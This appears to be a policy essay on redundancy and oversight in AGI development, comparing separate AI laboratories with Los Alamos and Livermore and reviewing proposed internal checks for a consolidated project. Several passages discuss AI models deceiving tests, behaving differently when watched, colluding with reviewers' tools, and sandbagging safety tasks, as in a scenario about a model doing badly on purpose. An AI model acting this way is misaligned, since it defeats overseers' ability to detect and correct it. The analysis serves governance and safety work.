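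The evidence is better that laboratories share more errors when they build on each other's models. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models with the same base architecture. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Training on a rival's output could also spread mistakes between models with different bases.

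Laboratories also share training methods. Agents at several companies have learned to cheat on tasks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally let graders read their models' reasoning. These are actual laboratory failures, so they are more relevant than exam results, but there are too few to estimate β. Shared outside firms, such as the testing contractor in the 2026 incidents, are another common cause of failure.

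Chips and cloud providers have little influence on what a model learns, but laboratories that share them can be hit by the same theft, sabotage or loss of service, as with the blockade of Taiwan mentioned earlier. Two laboratories that kept their weights with the same cloud company could have both sets stolen in one break-in. The experiments on shared errors don't measure these risks, and an estimate would have to start from a list of each laboratory's suppliers.

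Staff who change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI, take habits and assumptions with them. Nobody seems to have measured how much this contributes to shared faults. The 1986 experiment suggests that preventing such moves would achieve less than one might hope. The programmers at the two universities worked 3,000 miles apart, yet every correlated failure involved programs from both. One participant with more than ten years' professional experience shared failures with a student who had none.

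### From test errors to misalignment

Exam errors are a poor proxy for misalignment. An exam has an answer key, and a model usually has no reason to hide its mistakes, whereas a misaligned model might deliberately pass every test. Two models could therefore share most of their factual errors and still have quite different aims, or share few errors and have similar aims.

Rival laboratories may still share the causes of misalignment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that serious misalignment in one company's model is evidence about other companies' models, because faulty rewards and the other suspected causes are not specific to one way of training. A developer should therefore have to explain why it doesn't expect the same problem in its own models.

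The evidence from behavioural experiments is more mixed. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found misaligned behaviour in most of the mainstream models it tested, but its form varied by model family, and some families showed opposite tendencies in scenarios about loyalty and about self-preservation. If this pattern holds for more dangerous behaviour, several laboratories might all produce misaligned models, but those models would have different goals and might cooperate less easily.

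*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared models on 37 kinds of behaviour and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on others. This is mildly encouraging for a country with several laboratories, because it suggests that some models are better aligned overall and that tests could help identify them. The pattern could also be a side effect of developers using similar training for many goals.

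Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. The same difficulty applies to an AI catastrophe, which must also almost never happen. Test errors are a good reason not to assume that β is near zero, but they can't show whether the right figure for misalignment is 0.2 or 0.8.

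### Putting a measured correlation into the example

An example can still show how much a correlation of the size found in tests would matter. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) compared pairs drawn from four models and found correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between one model answering a question correctly and the other doing so. Suppose that three laboratories' failures are correlated to the same degree, and that each laboratory has a 0.1 chance of failing.

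Let *s* be the chance that a shared cause makes all three laboratories fail, and *u* each laboratory's chance of failing independently. Each laboratory's total risk is then *s* + *u* − *su* = 0.1, and the correlation between any two of them is *s*(1 − *u*)/0.1. For a correlation of 0.40, *u* = 0.06 and *s* ≈ 0.043. All three fail with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*³, which is also about 0.043, since three independent failures rarely coincide.

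| Arrangement | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, no correlation | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Three laboratories, correlation 0.40 | 0.205 | 0.043 |
| Three laboratories, correlation 0.52 | 0.184 | 0.055 |
| One consolidated project | 0.100 | 0.100 |

It is harsh to assume that a shared cause always strikes every laboratory. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) makes a milder assumption, that a common factor raises or lowers every model's risk and each model also has its own random variation. With the same correlations, that method gives a chance of about 0.03 to 0.04 that all three laboratories fail.

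If the disaster requires all three laboratories to fail, they are only about two to three times as safe as one project on either method. A merged project could match that if better security and less haste cut its own risk by about half to two-thirds, whereas it would need a 99% cut if the laboratories failed independently. If one failure is enough to cause the disaster, correlation strengthens the case for separate laboratories, because it lowers their combined risk from 2.7 times that of a single project to about twice.

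## Two laboratories in one state programme: Los Alamos and Livermore

A government that takes over AGI development could still divide the work between laboratories. Since 1952 the United States has paid two rival laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, to design its nuclear weapons and look for faults in each other's work. Both depend on the same government, so their history gives some idea of how much independence a single national project can allow.

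### Who wanted a second laboratory

The Manhattan Project had some redundancy inside Los Alamos. Its scientists worked on two bomb designs at once, so work on implosion was already under way when they learned that a plutonium gun bomb would blow itself apart. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study that Congress ordered, describes this as the original nuclear design competition.

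The demand for a second laboratory came from a dispute over the hydrogen bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee how to respond. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired the committee, and none of its members would endorse a high-priority effort to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on it anyway. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was still doing too little and wanted a competitor.

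Los Alamos and its allies on the committee objected that few physicists had the necessary skills, and that a rival laboratory would take some of them and slow the work it was supposed to speed up. In December 1951 the committee turned Teller down. Oppenheimer's summary of the meeting left out the discussion of a second laboratory, according to *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*, part of the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

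Teller's supporters then bypassed the committee. Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) recounts that Thomas Murray, one of the Atomic Energy commissioners, flew to Berkeley, where the physicist Ernest Lawrence ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory. David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, got Teller a briefing at the Pentagon in March 1952. Teller later recalled that Lawrence encouraged him to argue for the new laboratory and promised his full support if the government agreed. Lawrence also had a site ready at Livermore, where his staff were already building an accelerator. The new laboratory opened there on 2 September 1952 and aimed to be a "new ideas" laboratory, according to its anniversary history (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2022).

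Two months later Los Alamos successfully tested the first full-scale hydrogen device. The critics had been right that the country could build one without Livermore. But the second laboratory was also meant to guard against blind spots among the designers, so it had to try things that Los Alamos would not.

Livermore's first few designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left much of its steel tower standing. From 1955 Livermore's designs began to work, and over the following decades the two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions, which helped to make warheads small enough for submarines. The programme could withstand Livermore's early failures because the country already had working weapons from Los Alamos. If the only laboratory had taken the same risks, its failures would have set back the whole programme.

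### The Polaris warhead

Livermore's best-known early success was the W47, the warhead for Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. The warhead also became one of the worst known failures in the American stockpile.

A warhead is "one-point safe" if setting off its conventional explosive at a single point, as a bullet or fire might, causes no significant nuclear explosion. In October 1958 a safety test of the design for Livermore's W47 warhead produced a nuclear explosion equal to about 100 tons of TNT. Within weeks the United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing, so Livermore could not test a redesigned core. It instead put a strip of neutron-absorbing material inside the hollow core of each warhead to prevent a chain reaction. A small motor was supposed to pull the strip out when the warhead was armed.

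The strip deteriorated in storage. The journalist Eric Schlosser writes in his history *Command and Control* (2013) that it corroded and stuck, and that the motor was too weak to remove it. Other accounts describe it as a wire that became brittle and could break. Either way, enough of it could stay inside the core to turn the warhead into a dud.

Historians disagree on how many W47 warheads would have failed. Schlosser puts the share at perhaps 75% or more, while other published estimates range from 50% to 75%. Some accounts apply the 75% figure only to the more powerful of the warhead's two versions, as it stood in 1966. All these figures are engineers' judgements about parts they had inspected, because nobody fired a large sample of old warheads.

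According to Schlosser, a routine examination of warheads revealed the problem in 1963. Livermore tried for about four years to repair the mechanism but failed, and the Navy had to replace the warheads with ones whose cores were one-point safe without a strip.

In May 1962 the submarine USS Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile with a live W47 warhead across the Pacific, and the warhead exploded with a force of 600 kilotons. The National Interest's *The U.S. Military's Worst Fear* describes this as the only complete test of an American strategic nuclear missile. The test showed that one warhead worked that day, but it gave no warning of faults that develop in storage and can later appear in hundreds of warheads at once.

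Having many copies of the warhead gave much less protection than it seemed to. If planners expected a tenth of the warheads to fail and aimed two at each target, they would expect both to fail 1% of the time. If the true failure rate was 50%, both would fail 25% of the time, and if it was 75%, both would fail 56% of the time. Reducing the risk to 1% at that rate would take 16 warheads per target, the entire load of a Polaris submarine.

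The strip was a common-cause failure within one design, but it did not disable the whole arsenal, because the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles carried other warheads, some of them designed at Los Alamos. That is the best argument for the second laboratory in this case, but it is weakened by the fact that the faulty design came from Livermore, which was itself the second laboratory. Published accounts also credit the discovery to inspectors rather than to reviewers at Los Alamos.

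### Why tests and experts missed other faults

Other warheads besides the W47 had reliability problems. *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and colleagues, 1987) lists the W47 first among five warheads in its section on stockpile reliability. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) reported that a third of all designs deployed since 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, nuclear tests had also revealed the problem, although designers had thought all the weapons reliable.

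All three authors worked at Livermore and were arguing against tighter limits on testing. Their critics blamed many of the problems on a lack of thorough testing before the weapons entered service. The W47 fits that explanation, since the halt in testing had prevented a proper redesign, and inspectors later found its fault without a nuclear explosion. But two of the cases Miller and colleagues cited are harder to explain this way. The W68 and W84, both newer warheads, produced smaller explosions than experienced designers had predicted from the production specifications, and nobody could explain why.

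The United States stopped nuclear testing again in 1992. Miller and colleagues had expected experts' judgement to start deteriorating within as little as three to five years of such a halt. In a later assessment, *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller wrote that the country had kept its confidence in the weapons since 1992 without explosive tests. The government had paid for new experiments and much better computer simulations, and the laboratories relied more on checking each other's work.

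### How the laboratories check each other

In the testing era, nuclear tests usually settled whether a design worked, and the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now. Those reviews could still be decisive. Livermore had developed a laser powered by a nuclear bomb and begun preliminary tests when Los Alamos showed that the concept was not feasible. A trailing or less expert group might have doubted the laser without being able to show what was wrong with it.

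Today the two laboratories mostly compare calculations. They use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure. When their results are similar, they have more reason to trust the calculations, and when the results differ, they look for the cause. Intensive comparison of the two plutonium models has settled some long-standing disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in both laboratories' simulations.

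The Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process makes this routine. Each laboratory's director chooses questions about the safety, reliability and effectiveness of the weapons the laboratory is responsible for. A team at the other laboratory answers them with its own models and reports directly to the director who asked. The director considers that report and the response from the laboratory's own designers before writing an annual letter on the state of the weapons. No funding depends on the result, which makes the teams more willing to share what they know. But the director whose laboratory is under review chooses the questions, so a fault that nobody suspects may receive no attention. A 2003 law also requires separate "red teams", which challenge the designers' assumptions more broadly.

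The government has occasionally paid for more thorough reviews. In 1996 and 1997 it had two separate teams reassess the W76, another submarine warhead, including its design, test history and inspection records. It later replaced this method with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome.

### What the 2015 study found

The National Academies committee judged the laboratories' peer review "healthy and robust". Each laboratory takes part in roughly 800 reviews a year, about half of them purely internal. The committee warned that insiders can be too close to a design to see its subtle weaknesses, and some of the best examples it heard involved outsiders. At Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, staff had missed a mathematical error in a safety system despite several in-house reviews. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had never worked on weapons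 systems, found it. In another case, someone who had worked with nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both Los Alamos and Livermore adopted it.

The committee looked for clear cases where peer review had missed a problem and found none. This offers limited reassurance, because there has been no nuclear test since 1992 to expose a fault that both design laboratories missed, and most of the committee's examples came from the laboratories themselves. The committee also found few cases where a review had led to a major change of course. It explained that the designers are usually right and find many of their own mistakes while preparing for a review.

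Design competition was in much worse shape. The laboratories had not held a full competition, from new idea to engineering prototype, since 1992. The committee expected that in about a decade no staff would be left with hands-on experience of designing and testing weapons. It recommended periodic competitions to build prototypes that would never enter service. Ten years later the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that studies nuclear strategy, found that critical design skills had atrophied and called for prototype or new warhead programmes to train people.

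A laboratory that no longer designs anything will eventually have few people able to review a competitor's design. A second AI laboratory that only inspected models might similarly lose its ability to understand them, probably much faster.

Los Alamos and Livermore had one large competition after 1992, to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Each team criticised the other's design in front of officials and military customers before the two had discussed the problems privately. The reviews improved both designs but left lasting resentment between the laboratories. According to Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough*, in March 2007 the government chose Livermore's design, which was more cautious and based on earlier tests, over a more creative, untested one from Los Alamos. Congress then cancelled the programme before either laboratory built a prototype.

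### What was separate and what was shared

Los Alamos and Livermore are independent in some ways and closely tied in others.

| | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| People | Own directors and designers | Staff and managers move between the laboratories |
| Methods | Different codes and plutonium models | Pressure to share codes and ways of analysing results |
| Evidence | Own calculations and experiments | Records of past nuclear tests |
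| Management | Own chains of command inside each laboratory | The University of California ran both for half a century |
| Money and orders | Separate projects | The same federal agency, military customers and Congress |
| Non-nuclear parts | Two largely separate Sandia teams in the Cold War | One Sandia programme spread over two sites |

Most of the benefit of having two laboratories comes from their separate staff and methods. A Los Alamos reviewer's career does not depend on the manager of the Livermore design, and a mistake in Livermore's code will not automatically appear in the Los Alamos calculation. Some observers told the National Academies committee that staff moves and shared codes could erode this advantage. If each laboratory independently misses 10% of faults, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time, but if half of each laboratory's misses come from a shared cause, that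 figure rises to about 5%.

Los Alamos and Livermore cannot easily avoid relying on the same evidence. Both need the records of old nuclear tests because the United States no longer carries out new ones, so a measurement error from the 1960s could mislead them both. Two AI laboratories in one consolidated project would have the same problem if they shared training data.

The shared funder and chain of command are the largest remaining weakness. One government decision ended nuclear testing at both laboratories in 1992, and one vote in Congress could cancel both of their designs. A second state AI laboratory could provide a second model lineage and training pipeline, but separate code would not help if a president gave both laboratories the same bad order.

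### Sagan's objections

More backups don't always make a system safer. After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

First, an added component can cause the others to fail. Any new guard might be a traitor who helps attackers get past the rest. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards murdered her in 1984. The strip in the W47 is a closer parallel, since Livermore added it to protect against an accident but it disabled the warheads. A second AI laboratory would likewise create another store of weights that could be stolen.

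Second, people may work less carefully when they think someone else is checking. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm what the first had seen, but he couldn't get a clear view and reported only that there were two helicopters. Carroll (2004) recounts in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* that each pilot assumed the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

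The effect doesn't have to be large to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If one reviewer misses 10% of faults, two equally careful, independent reviewers would both miss only 1%. But if each relaxes and misses 32%, the pair miss about 10%, no better than the single reviewer. The weapons laboratories may have avoided this so far, since the National Academies committee described designers recalculating everything before a review.

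Third, a backup can encourage people to take greater risks. In January 1986 engineers warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger's boosters from working. Managers went ahead with the launch partly because each joint had a second seal behind the first. The cold affected both seals, and all seven astronauts died. An AI project might similarly rely on a second laboratory to catch problems, and release a model earlier than it would have without that check.

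The evidence for these effects in security work is limited. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-cause failures. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, described further ways in which extra guards could backfire, and cited interviews suggesting that some of these had occurred at American nuclear plants. But he noted that such arguments don't rule out a benefit from more guards, as Sagan had acknowledged. The arguments are reasons to look closely at how a second laboratory would work, but they don't show that having only one is safer by default.

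### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A faulty W47 warhead was inert until someone inspected it. The Navy had years to find the fault and replace the warheads, and in the meantime the missiles could still deter an enemy who believed they worked. A misaligned model might act before reviewers finished checking it, and a more capable model could do more harm. Livermore's failed tests did little harm because a weak explosion in the desert does not spread, but a failed experiment at a second AI laboratory could cause the disaster that the laboratory was supposed to prevent.

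Warheads also cannot copy themselves, so inspectors can count them, withdraw a faulty type and confirm that every one has come back. But once a model's weights have escaped, shutting down the original laboratory does not stop the copies.

A capable AI model might behave differently because reviewers are watching, argue for its own reliability and collude with the reviewers' tools, especially if the reviewers need other AI models to read its logs. A Livermore warhead design can do none of these things when Los Alamos reviews it. Independent staff and separate employers protect a nuclear review fairly well, but they would not be enough for an AI review unless the reviewers' tools were also trustworthy.

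Reviewers of an AI model could run it thousands of times in a day, an advantage over Los Alamos and Livermore, which have not been able to detonate a warhead since 1992. Repeated runs would help most with faults that a model is unlikely to conceal. But the reviewers would have little time with each model. The two teams that reassessed the W76 worked on a design that stayed the same for years, whereas an AI laboratory could replace its model several times during a review of that length.

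## Checks proposed for the inside of a single AGI project

A government that merged its AI laboratories and kept no second laboratory like Livermore would have to build checks into the project itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) set out the most detailed plan for this in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She took no position on whether a merger would be wise.

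Under her plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but the project would need an expert board's approval to start using a new model.

### Warnings and complaints

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability, and whenever effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) had grown by a set multiple. OpenAI's policy called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's called for them after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting a capability to be well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders have time to respond.

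For emergencies, she proposes copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 document, any official could write a message, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once. No recipient could keep the warning from the others, although the agency itself could have withheld it.

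Slower disputes would go to a dissent channel. Some government dissent channels do little more than make leaders aware of a complaint. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a three-person panel must reach a decision, the employee can appeal, and a surrogate can argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. She also wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, which is hard to prove about a model that hasn't yet caused harm.

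### Pauses, the board and the auditors

An employee who fears an extreme and imminent risk can tell one designated contact, who halts the training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Senior staff take turns as the contact, and they stay away from the model while on duty in case it has learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.

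Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. But short pauses would cause little delay. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, there would be about one false alarm a month. If each false alarm stops training for an hour, the project loses about 0.14% of its time. The stronger version therefore seems better, unless restarting a run is slow or expensive.

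The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. One model for it is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, though that board can only make recommendations. The president appoints its members, up to five, and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would vote before the project began a model's main training, began its later training, used it internally or gave it access to more systems. Each time, a supermajority would have to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. She concedes that nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model, so her rules would probably cause long delays.

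Internal auditors would check that the project followed its rules and that its safety methods worked. They might work under a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage and have no other duties, since people who also manage the work might be tempted to play down the danger.

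| Check | Single points it addresses | What it shares with the project |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and emergency messages | Model lineage, chain of command | The project's own tests, which a model may deceive |
| Dissent panel | Chain of command | An employer, if internal auditors sit on the panel |
| Staff pauses | Model lineage, training pipeline | One contact who carries out every pause |
| Board | Model lineage, chain of command | A president who picks its members; evidence from the project's teams |
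| Internal audit | Training pipeline, model lineage | The project's training records |
| Risk team | Model lineage | The project's evidence, and perhaps its models |

None of these checks does much to protect the weight store, although the design also calls for an emergency plan in case of theft.

Internal audit looks most useful for the training pipeline. Auditors could have caught Anthropic's grading error from the company's training records, without needing a rival model. Checking the model lineage would be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach to safety research its own team, which brings in different ideas, but all the teams would study the same models. She would also let the risk team use the project's models as forecasters if the board agreed, so a misaligned model might be estimating how dangerous it was.

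### A warning two days before a deadline

Suppose a consolidated project is in the last stage of training a new model. On Friday the board will vote on whether to let the model start doing AI research, and the director has promised the White House results within a month. On Wednesday an engineer finds that the model does better on some safety tasks when she adds random noise to it. Agent-4 showed the same warning sign in AI 2027, and she suspects the model has been doing those tasks badly on purpose.

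Her team has to report the result at once only if it counts as a listed capability. Deception would probably be on the list, but her team leader could call the result a bug and leave it for the next quarterly report. She can still ask for a pause without his permission. The contact stops the run at 8 p.m., and by 9 p.m. she has sent a written justification to the auditors and the risk team. If the threat seems credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch hear about it within several more hours.

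The contact is the first person who could block the warning, either by refusing to act or by not answering the phone. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions no deputy. She would cut the data centres off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote off switch, so even a presidential order to halt training would go through the same contact. This measure protects the weight store but creates a new single point of failure in the chain of command. If the contact has a 10% chance of failing to act, the pause will fail at least that often, however many other people know about the danger. With two contacts on duty at once, either of whom could stop the run, the chance of both failing would be 1% if their failures were independent.

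The warning might also not get past the first review. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to settle safety issues below board level where they can, though she warns against hasty fixes that make bad behaviour worse. She also says technical teams should present a safety case to the board before training resumes. It isn't clear which rule applies to a pause of a few hours. If staff can end such a pause themselves, a senior reviewer who is worried about Friday's vote could accept that the noise experiment was faulty and restart the run without telling the board. The engineer could prevent this by also sending an emergency message, which would reach the board and the reviewers at the same time.

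Once the board knows about the warning, one person can no longer easily dismiss it, because resuming the run takes a supermajority. If that means four votes out of five, any two members can keep the run stopped. In the race ending of AI 2027, the Oversight Committee voted six to four to keep using Agent-4. Under a two-thirds rule, the motion would have needed seven votes and failed.

If the pause never happens, the vote on Friday gives the project another chance to catch the problem. But the team leader who dismissed the result may also write the safety case, and he could leave the result out. The risk team submits its own estimate, which will reflect the result only if someone has told the team about it or the team can read the experiment logs. The dissent panel is unlikely to finish in two days. Even if the board hears everything, it would still have to interpret an ambiguous result without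 a second analysis from a model of another lineage.

### Gladstone's version

The Gladstone report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, focuses much more on spies and saboteurs. It recommends building the project a new data centre, far from cities, because teams studying whether an existing one could be made secure enough had so far concluded that it couldn't.

If an attacker disables the project's only secure site, the project must either stop work or move its models somewhere they are easier to steal. The Harrises say that a $20,000 attack could disable a multibillion-dollar facility for six months, and that preventing it would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. Spreading the computers over several states would make the project less dependent on one site, but intelligence specialists told the Harrises that the links between sites would be too vulnerable. A secure standby site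 might be safer, but the project would have to pay for machines it might never use.

For the riskiest training runs, the Harrises want several leaders to sign off, each responsible for a different concern, such as strategy, security or control of the AI. They also like a former intelligence executive's idea of an ombudsman for AI control, a technical expert with some authority over development and use of the models. The ombudsman would report directly to the project's leaders, so warnings would reach the top quickly. But those leaders may be the people who most want to meet the deadline, and they would find a board with powers from Congress harder to ignore than an ombudsman.

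The Harrises' plan is stronger on communication between overseers and researchers. It calls for them to talk directly and constantly, because insiders told the Harrises that some laboratories use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. In the example, an overseer who spoke to the engineer on Wednesday could have learned of her result whatever her team leader thought of it. The plan would also require staff to report problems.

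The Harrises use nuclear weapons control as one model for the chain of command, but leave open how many people should approve a major decision. They admit that checks slow the work and that security requires a small group at the top. Their plan is therefore hard to combine with one that lets any technical employee stop a training run.

### One project to train models, several companies to sell them

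Some proposals would centralize only part of the work. Forethought suggested limiting a central project to safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. The project would have to provide private companies with models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would adapt them and sell access.

A fuller version of the proposal appeared in the comments on Forethought's note. The project could also do the further training needed for safety tests and for agents that carry out AI research, but nothing else. More than five companies would turn its models into products and test them for particular uses. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its models for political lobbying. Only one organisation would be allowed to scale up pre-training, so Western laboratories would not race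 to cut corners. According to the proposal, more work is needed to find out whether anyone could keep the project within these limits.

This arrangement was meant to limit the project's power and does less to address technical faults. A hidden flaw in the base model could reach every company's products, a common-cause failure. But the companies would have their own engineers and good commercial reasons to complain. If each of five companies had an independent 30% chance of noticing the flaw, there would be an 83% chance that at least one noticed it.

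But they might notice it too late. The companies would get a model only after the project had trained it, and the project could keep its best model to itself. Its research agents would also stay inside, so a model like Agent-4 could help build its successor before any outside company examined either.

Forethought also described the opposite arrangement, in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. This would impose checkpoints similar to Hastings-Woodhouse's on rival companies without merging them. The central body would be a single point of failure for decisions, but it could ask one laboratory to examine another's model.

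### Auditors under the September 2026 accord

The internal teams, outside auditors and board committees promised under the White House accord are similar checks for companies that remain separate. Each board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so it may still learn of a problem that one of them misses or plays down.

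The accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe one testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and outsiders may find it hard to compare the results. But auditors who use different methods are less likely to share a blind spot. A merger would probably replace these separate audits with one, unless the government paid for two.

None of these checks lets an auditor or an employee stop a training run. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, but the accord is voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The head of Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’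 accord*. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work.

Stan (2026) reported in October, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the government's task force had also told laboratories to report incidents. CNA reported that the signatories also agreed at the December meeting to announce by the end of the month how they would put their internal controls in place. The auditors' independence will depend on whom the companies hire and how much the companies let them see.

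### Internal checks or outside rivals

Forethought objected that a single project's checks and balances would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. A rival laboratory can stay in business without the leading laboratory's approval, but within a single project a director could move a troublesome auditor to another job, and a president could appoint compliant board members or leave seats empty.

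But a rival's safeguards are also a matter of policy, and competition gives the rival a reason to weaken them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore it, though competition from China would remain a concern.

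*America's Superintelligence Project* proposes that private investors keep funding more capable models in return for a share of the profits, while the government pays for security, control of the models and oversight. The Harrises argue that companies underspend on all three because the market doesn't reward that spending enough.

Forethought replies that companies can also compete to be safer, as far as customers want safety and can recognise it. Customers can tell when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they could not see that graders were reading Claude's reasoning during training. Competition is therefore least likely to protect the parts of a training pipeline that only insiders can see, where well-funded auditors could help most.

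The earlier arithmetic shows roughly how much it matters that internal checks last. If a project's inspectors catch half of its failures, three independent laboratories have to catch about 82% of each other's failures to do as well. If there is an even chance that someone has removed the inspectors before a failure, the project's risk rises from 0.05 to 0.075, and the laboratories have to catch only about 72%.

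That calculation assumes that the removal is unrelated to the danger. But leaders have most reason to overrule a board when it is about to stop something they badly want, perhaps in the last months of a race with China. The inspectors might work well for years on minor faults and be gone when a major one appeared. Forethought's objection is strongest in such cases, and when the leaders want to misuse the models. It is weaker for honest mistakes, since a director who doesn't know that a grader is faulty has no reason to dismiss the auditor who might find out.

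Rival laboratories could also be removed. The government took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026 and could try to merge the companies. But removing a laboratory is far more noticeable than weakening an audit team.

A project's checks would be harder to remove if people outside the project controlled them. Congress could set up the board by law, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, so that a director could not abolish it. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it. The findings go to Congress twice a year, and the Pentagon must publish them within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security. That exception could cover most of the important information about an AGI project, but members of Congress would still notice if the reports stopped.
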